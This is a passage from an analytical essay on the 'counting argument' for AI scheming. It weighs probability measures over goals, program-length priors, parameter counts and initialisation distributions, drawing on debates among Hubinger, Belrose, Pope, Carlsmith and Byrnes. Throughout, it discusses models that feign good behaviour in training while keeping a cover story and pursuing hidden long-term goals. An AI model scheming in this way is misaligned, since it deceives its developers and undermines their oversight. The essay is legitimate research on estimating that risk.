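Two approaches keep some of what Lebesgue measure provides. *Integration with filters* (Bottazzi and Eskew, 2020) extends the approach of Benci and colleagues and allows sets to have infinitesimal sizes, calculated from their shares of finite samples of points. The sizes depend on a rule for which collections of samples count. *Prevalence* develops a translation-invariant meaning of "almost every" without giving sets probabilities. A set is negligible if some probability distribution, confined to a suitably small part of the space (a compact set), gives the set probability zero wherever the set is moved. But a set that contains a ball is never negligible. If a model strictly prefers to scheme,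 or strictly prefers not to, small enough changes to its utilities usually won't reverse that preference. Both classes of goals would then contain balls, so we couldn't say that almost every goal is a scheming goal or that almost every goal is benign.

### Product and Gaussian distributions

A product distribution draws the utility of each outcome independently. Independent normal draws meet Gallow's conditions for an infinite list of worlds, although one commenter doubted that any distribution could do so if the number of worlds were unlimited. Eldredge explains that a theorem by Kolmogorov guarantees that such distributions exist. Each factor must have a total size of exactly 1. If the total were 2, the size of the product would double with every new outcome, and if it were 1/2, the size would shrink to zero.

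For example, we can draw the utility of each outcome independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. This treats all outcomes alike, but when there are many outcomes, the draw is very unlikely to land close to any particular utility function. For each outcome, the chance that the drawn utility is within 0.1 of the one a given function assigns is at most 0.2. The chance that this holds for all of ten outcomes is at most 0.2^10, about one in ten million, and for infinitely many outcomes it is zero.

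We also have to choose a distribution for each outcome's utility, and with infinitely many outcomes this choice determines what all the goals are like. If we draw utilities uniformly, the law of large numbers implies that, with probability 1, exactly 10% of the outcomes on the list have a utility above 0.9, in the sense of natural density. If we square each uniform draw, the figure is about 5%, again with probability 1. So the two distributions put all their probability on sets of goals that don't overlap. Eldredge compares such distributions to two dice, one that always lands on an even number and one that always lands on an odd number.

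Gaussian distributions are the usual substitute for Lebesgue measure in infinite dimensions, according to *Constructive Quantum Field Theory on Curved Surfaces and Related Topics* (2025). If we draw a utility function from a Gaussian distribution, the utilities of any finite set of outcomes follow a joint normal distribution. We must choose the average utility of each outcome and the covariances, which describe how much the utilities vary and how closely they vary together. We can choose them so that 1,000 paperclips and 1,001 paperclips have almost equal utilities.

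But the variation can't be the same in every direction. *A convenient setting for infinite-dimensional analysis* (2024) shows that no isotropic measure, one that treats all directions alike, exists on an infinite-dimensional space with ordinary distances. For a Gaussian distribution, if infinitely many independent coordinates each have a variance of 1, the expected squared distance from the centre is infinite. The variances must shrink fast enough to have a finite total, as in the sequence 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. With those variances, the first coordinate accounts for about 61% of the total and the first ten for about 94%, so a few features of the outcomes largely determine which goals are likely.

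Suppose again that a model schemes if it gives the far future more weight than the present episode, but the weights can be negative and only their absolute values are compared. If the two weights are independent normal draws with mean zero and the same standard deviation, the probability of scheming is 50%. It rises to about 94% if the far-future weight has ten times the standard deviation of the present-episode weight, and falls to about 6% if it has a tenth.

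## Distributions used in place of a uniform one

Some defenders of the counting argument spread probability evenly over the bits that specify a program, or over the parameters of a neural network, rather than over goals. The resulting distributions over goals obey the standard rules of probability but give some goals far more weight than others, so the number of scheming goals no longer determines the probability of scheming.

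### Infinite strings of coin flips

In the comments under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, objected that the essay had counted the wrong things. He said he usually thinks of the counting argument as a count over infinite bit strings (endless sequences of 0s and 1s). Nora Belrose, who co-wrote the essay, replied that no probability distribution gives every infinite bit string the same probability, and that Hubinger's distribution favours short programs. Hubinger answered that each bit in his distribution is a fair coin flip, and that the bias towards short programs follows from this.

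Hubinger is right that every infinite bit string has the same probability. With fair coin flips, the probability that a string starts with a particular sequence of n bits is 1/2^n. The probability of a whole infinite string is at most 1/2^n for every n, so it must be zero. This causes no contradiction, because infinite bit strings are uncountable. If we read each string as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1, the coin-flip distribution is the uniform distribution on that interval.

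But giving every infinite string probability zero rules out very few distributions, as it does for points on an interval. A coin that lands on 1 nine times out of ten does this too. Hubinger applies indifference to the bits, and fair flips meet a stronger condition, which is that all opening sequences of the same length are equally likely.

Belrose is right about the programs. In Hubinger's construction, a universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program) reads the string one bit at a time until it has a complete program. To recognise where a program ends, the machine needs a code in which no program is the beginning of another. Suppose there are only three programs, 0, 10 and 110:

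- The machine gets program 0 if the first flip is 0, which has probability 1/2.
- It gets program 10 if the first two flips are 1 and 0, which has probability 1/4.
- It gets program 110 with probability 1/8.
- If the first three flips are all 1, which also has probability 1/8, it gets no program.

If we discard the strings that contain no program and divide the other probabilities by 7/8, the three programs have probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7.

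Description-length weighting gives a program of L bits a starting weight of 1/2^L, which is the probability that a sequence of fair coin flips begins with that program. Each extra bit halves the weight, so shorter programs have more.

This bias comes from letting the machine stop reading after different numbers of bits. Belrose attributes it instead to the requirement that the program halt. No procedure can identify all the strings that fail this requirement on a universal machine, but discarding them divides every remaining weight by the same number, so program 0 is twice as likely as program 10 both before and after.

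No uniform distribution exists over the programs of a universal machine, because the programs form an infinite list. Predicting scheming depends on the distribution over programs, since a program determines the goal. Suppose there are three programs, and program 0 has probability 4/7. If only program 0 has a scheming goal, the probability of scheming is 4/7, even though just one goal in three is a scheming goal. If only the other two programs have scheming goals, the probability is 3/7.

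### What the number of goals still contributes

Another commenter, Steven Byrnes, calls the counting argument and the simplicity argument two sides of the same coin. A program that doesn't specify its goal is shorter than one that does, and it could take its goal from whatever bits come next. Many different sequences of bits could follow it, so counting the possible strings favours the shorter program.

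We can check the equivalence on 40-bit strings. A 10-bit program leaves 30 bits free, so 2^30 of the strings begin with it. A 20-bit program leaves 20 bits free, so 2^20 of them begin with it. The shorter program therefore begins 1,024 times as many strings, and description-length weighting also gives it 1,024 times the weight.

However, this is a count of strings, and infinitely many scheming goals can have no more weight than a single benign one. Suppose the only benign goal has a 10-bit description, and there are 16 scheming goals at every length from 15 bits upwards. The scheming goals at 15 bits have a total weight of 16/2^15, or 1/2,048, and the total halves with each additional bit of length. All the scheming goals together have a weight of 1/1,024, the same as the benign goal, so the probability of scheming is 50%.

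With 1,600 scheming goals at each length instead of 16, the probability would be about 99%. So a count can still support the argument even if the simplest benign goal is simpler than the simplest scheming goal, which Hubinger grants for the sake of argument. But the result depends on how many scheming goals have descriptions only slightly longer than the benign goal's, because the infinitely many goals with much longer descriptions add almost nothing to the probability.

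The commenter who gave the lottery example asked what counting possibilities contributes once their weights differ. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, we can be confident that its probability of heads is close to 0.6, even though almost every possible value is wrong. A defender of the argument replied that one multiplies the number of possibilities by their relative probabilities. That is correct, but the argument then needs an estimate of those probabilities as well as a count.

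### Dependence on the machine

In 1964, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a method of prediction that weights hypotheses by their description length. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that it essentially solves the problem of how to learn from experience. In their view, it reconciles Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits the observations with William of Ockham's advice to keep only the simplest, by giving some weight to every program that fits and more weight to shorter ones.

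But the length of a description depends on the machine that reads it. Suppose a scheming goal takes 30 bits on one machine and a benign goal takes 50. The scheming goal is then 2^20, or about a million, times as likely. On another machine, the lengths might be reversed, which would make the benign goal about a million times as likely. Twenty bits is a small difference, since three characters of ordinary text usually take 24.

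A theorem limits this dependence. Any universal machine can imitate any other if we first give it a translation program, so the shortest description of a goal on one machine is longer than on the other by at most the length of that program. This limit is the same for every goal, but it can be as large as we like, depending on which machines we choose.

For example, we could build a machine that passes the rest of its string to an ordinary universal machine if the string begins with ten 1s, and otherwise outputs the paperclip goal. The new machine is still universal, because it can run any ordinary program with ten 1s in front. But the paperclip goal now has a probability of at least 1 − 1/1,024, or 99.9%. If we build in a benign goal instead, that goal gets at least 99.9%. Less contrived machines can also easily differ by 20 bits, so a defender can't avoid the dependence on the choice of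 machine just by rejecting these two as contrived.

Evidence usually reduces the effect of the starting weights. If each observation is twice as probable under one hypothesis as under another, 20 observations are enough to cancel a 20-bit disadvantage. Rathmanner and Hutter cite limits on the total prediction error as evidence that the method performs very well. But if a schemer and a benign model behave identically in training, every observation of that behaviour is equally probable under both hypotheses, so the ratio between them stays at a million to one however long training lasts.

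Belrose and Pope accept that simple hypotheses are more likely if "simple" means having a short description in an efficient language, one that gives likely hypotheses short descriptions. But they object that "simple" then just means "likely". If training produced three goals with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, an efficient code would describe them as 0, 10 and 11. We would have to know the probabilities before choosing the code, just as we have to know a smooth distribution before finding a coordinate that makes it uniform.

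Carlsmith, in *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, also writes that without an objective sense of simplicity, it matters more to specify which sense one means. He considers "parameter simplicity", which depends on how many of a network's parameters it uses to encode an algorithm. This measure doesn't require choosing a programming language. If a network can encode one goal with five fewer 16-bit parameters than another, and the spare parameters can take any value without affecting its behaviour, then 2^80 times as many parameter settings encode the first goal. But the number of parameters a goal requires depends on what else the network has learned. A network that already represents its users' interests for other reasons might need very few extra parameters to pursue them.

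Description length also ignores running time. Byrnes points out that scheming takes more computation than honesty, because the model has to keep track of both the truth and its cover story. A speed prior, which gives slow programs less weight, would therefore favour honest models. If each doubling of the running time halves a program's weight, as one extra bit does, a schemer that takes 64 times as long has its weight divided by 64, but one that takes 1% longer loses only about 1% of its weight. Byrnes likewise thinks this evidence against scheming might be extremely weak.

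### Finite caps

Hubinger says he usually prefers to cap the total computation, so that there are only finitely many possibilities. A program that runs for at most T steps and reads at most one bit per step can read at most T bits. A machine with N bits of memory has at most 2^N settings. For example, a model with a billion 16-bit parameters has 2^(16 billion) settings. This number has almost five billion digits, but it is finite, so we can give every setting the same probability.

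A finite cap makes a uniform distribution possible, but we still have to choose what to treat as equally likely. Suppose a machine has three bits and therefore eight settings. Six settings produce the same benign goal, and the other two each produce a different scheming goal. The probability of scheming is 1/4 if all settings are equally likely and 2/3 if all goals are.

Even for a single parameter, a uniform distribution over settings, or bit patterns, can differ greatly from one over values. Computers often store parameters as 32-bit floating-point numbers, a binary form of scientific notation with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the remaining digits. Positive finite numbers use 255 exponent values, 127 of which give numbers below 1. Each exponent value has the same number of bit patterns, about 8.4 million. If all the patterns for positive finite numbers are equally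 likely, the number is therefore below 1 with probability 127/255, or about 50%.

The largest of these numbers is about 3.4 × 10^38. If we instead draw a number uniformly between zero and this maximum, the probability that it is below 1 is about 3 in 10^39. So if a model schemed whenever some parameter was at least 1, the probability of scheming would be about 50% under the first distribution and almost 100% under the second.

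The two methods differ because floating-point numbers are much closer together near zero. There are as many of them between 1/4 and 1/2 as between 2^100 and 2^101. A uniform distribution over the bit patterns is therefore close to a log-uniform distribution over the numbers. In a format with equally spaced values, the two methods would give nearly the same result. Engineers choose a format for its speed, range and precision, so we can't infer from a count of its bit patterns which values training is likely to produce.

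A uniform draw of all 32 bits would also produce mostly broken networks. One pattern in 256 represents infinity or "not a number", the result of an invalid calculation such as 0/0. A network with 1,000 parameters would avoid all of these patterns only about 2% of the time, and a network with a million parameters almost never would. Carlsmith's restriction to models that earn high reward would exclude the broken networks, but we would still need to know how many of the working settings produce schemers, which we can't work out from the total number of settings.

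### The count for four-digit addition

Belrose and Pope give an example in which a uniform distribution exists but makes a false prediction. It concerns a network that Caballero and colleagues trained to add two four-digit numbers. Each number can be anything from 0 to 9,999, so there are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers. A function assigns an answer to each problem, which gives

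19,999^100,000,000 ≈ 1.10 × 10^430,100,828

possible functions. The network saw only 992 problems in training. A function that gets all of these right can give any answer to the other 99,999,008, which leaves about 2.75 × 10^430,096,561 functions.

If we choose one of these functions uniformly, its answer to each unseen problem is right with probability 1/19,999, so we should expect it to solve about 5,000 of them, or 0.005%. Belrose and Pope found that the share of functions that solve more than half was too small for standard high-precision software to compute, but we can set an upper limit on it. There are fewer than 2^99,999,008 ways to choose half of the unseen problems, and the function solves every problem in a given half with probability 1/19,999^49,999,504. Multiplying these shows that the share is less than one in 10^184,000,000.

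Yet trained networks do learn to solve problems they have not seen, even though they can represent functions that fit the training data and fail on new data. The count also implies that wider networks will do worse, because they can represent more functions, but they usually do better. Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for failing on a separate set of examples. The resulting networks fit the training data almost perfectly but were right less than 53% of the time on new data, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training produced a network that was right 98.5% of the time.

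Hubinger agrees that this count fails, but he blames counting functions instead of the programs or parameter settings that implement them. Many settings can implement the same function, because a short program leaves many bits free. A network would need about 14,000 bits to memorise the 992 answers, since each answer takes just over 14 bits. Suppose a general method for addition takes 1,000 bits. Then settings that contain the general method outnumber those that contain the memorised answers by about 2^13,000 to one, even if we let the memorising network do anything on unseen problems. A uniform distribution over settings can therefore predict that networks will generalise.

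This is a good defence of counting settings, but it doesn't establish whether most settings that earn high reward produce schemers. Hubinger concedes that researchers don't understand the parameter space of neural networks well enough to do that count effectively. Belrose adds that "more schemers" is at least understandable as a claim about functions, but as a claim about parameters it is empirical and could easily be false.

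Carlsmith replied that the addition example could support two arguments. The first is that counting is never a reason to take a possibility seriously. He disagrees, because someone who knew the problems with the principle of indifference, but nothing about machine learning, should not have been very surprised if networks had turned out to memorise their training data. The second is that training has a bias that also works against schemers. This argument needs some link between memorising and scheming, but a network that only memorises fails on new problems of the same kind, while a competent schemer would solve them. Success on unseen problems is therefore strong evidence against memorising but not against scheming.

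### The distribution of initial weights

Belrose objects that programs of different lengths are a poor model of deep learning, which adjusts the parameters of a network whose structure and size stay fixed. Those parameters already have a distribution, because engineers draw the network's weights at random before training, often from a normal distribution with a small standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.02, almost every weight is between −0.1 and 0.1. The probability that a weight's absolute value is below 1 is then nearly 100%, compared with about 50% for random bit patterns and almost zero for a uniform draw from the numerical range.

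Belrose thinks a correct argument about parameters would use this initial distribution instead of treating equal volumes as equally likely. In her view, this would no longer be a counting argument, because its probabilities would come from a known random process and not from the principle of indifference. She allows that the disagreement could be about terminology. But it affects what a defender has to show, because a larger number of scheming settings is not enough if the engineers' procedure rarely produces them.

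The initial distribution also doesn't determine the result of training. Suppose a network has one weight, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It earns high reward as a benign model if the weight is between 0.95 and 1.05, and as a schemer if the weight is between −1.2 and −0.8. If we keep drawing until we find a weight that earns high reward, we get a schemer 80% of the time, mainly because the scheming range is four times as wide.

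Training draws the starting weight once, then moves it in small steps that improve the score. Suppose that any starting weight above −0.5 moves to the benign range, and any weight below −0.5 moves to the scheming range. The probability of a schemer is then about 31%. If the engineers double the standard deviation of the initial draw, it rises to 40%. To predict this probability, we need to know which starting weights lead to which goals, not just how many settings are scheming or how probable those settings are under the initial distribution.

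As the layers of a randomly initialized network get wider, its outputs on any finite set of inputs approach a joint normal distribution, so a very wide random network behaves like a Gaussian process. A related tool, the neural tangent kernel, approximates how training changes such a network. Belrose suggested these methods as a realistic replacement for programs and bit strings. Hubinger called this "exactly the sort of counting argument that I like" but warned that such low-level properties are hard to connect to something like deception. Belrose replied that Hubinger should then make such an argument, because she had never seen one.

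Belrose and Pope expect the biases of real networks to make scheming less likely. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, while a schemer must change its behaviour sharply when it notices subtle signs that it could now succeed. They also argue that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of reasoning hard to implement. These are reasons to expect a low probability of scheming, but they don't yield a specific figure. They are weaker if developers train models to carry out long plans and respond to subtle cues, since a benign model would then need the same abilities.

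### Every reasonable measure

A defender of the counting argument can admit that nobody knows the right distribution but claim that most goals are misaligned under every reasonable one, so the choice doesn't matter. Commenters made versions of this claim in response to both Belrose and Pope's essay and the 2026 forum post about Bertrand's problem.

The post's author replied that this is "a counting argument about counting arguments" and is open to the same objections. To say that almost all measures agree, we need a way to measure sets of measures. Suppose there are 1,000 goals, ten of them benign, and we are unsure which distribution over them is correct. If our uncertainty doesn't favour any goal, each goal's average probability is 1/1,000, so the benign goals get 1%, the same result as counting the goals directly.

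We could instead treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely for the total probability of scheming. The average is then 50%, and only 1% of the distributions make scheming more than 99% likely. With an infinite list of goals, the first method isn't available, because no average of countably additive distributions makes all the goals equally probable.

The claim about reasonable measures can also be defended without counting them. If we had a short list of measures that we had good reason to take seriously, and each made scheming likely, we wouldn't need to decide how to weight them. This would be a fair argument, but a defender would have to provide the list and calculate how likely scheming is under each measure. Calling a measure unreasonable just because it makes benign goals likely would be circular.

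The commenter under the 2026 post argues that a distribution over a network's weights can make friendly AI likely only if someone adds a lot of specific, ad hoc information to it. That seems plausible for a network with random weights. But training adds a lot of specific information, and developers choose much of it to make models helpful. Using numbers he made up for illustration, the commenter gives a random superintelligent network an astronomically small chance of being friendly, but raises this to perhaps 50% after training, so nearly all of his final estimate comes from his view of training.

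A reader of Belrose and Pope's essay asks why the argument doesn't also rule out what deep learning does well. Language models, for instance, can follow instructions in languages that their instruction training didn't cover. The reader also cites an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, in which a model learned to play a video game where a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The model learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training episodes was enough for it to learn the intended rule, even though an enormous number of strange rules would also have fitted those episodes.

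Byrnes thinks we can learn little about more capable models from such cases. The game-playing model couldn't scheme, so training could correct its goal by changing what earned reward. A model that understands its situation could have almost any long-term goal and still choose the rewarded action. If he is right, many different goals again fit the training data, but we still don't know how probable each one is.

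Even if most goals were misaligned on every reasonable measure, most might not lead to scheming. A model that wants only gold coins in the present episode doesn't share human values, but its goal is benign in the sense used here. Suppose 99.9% of goals are misaligned on some measure, and 90% of those concern only the present episode. If all the other misaligned goals lead to scheming, the probability of scheming on that measure is about 10%.
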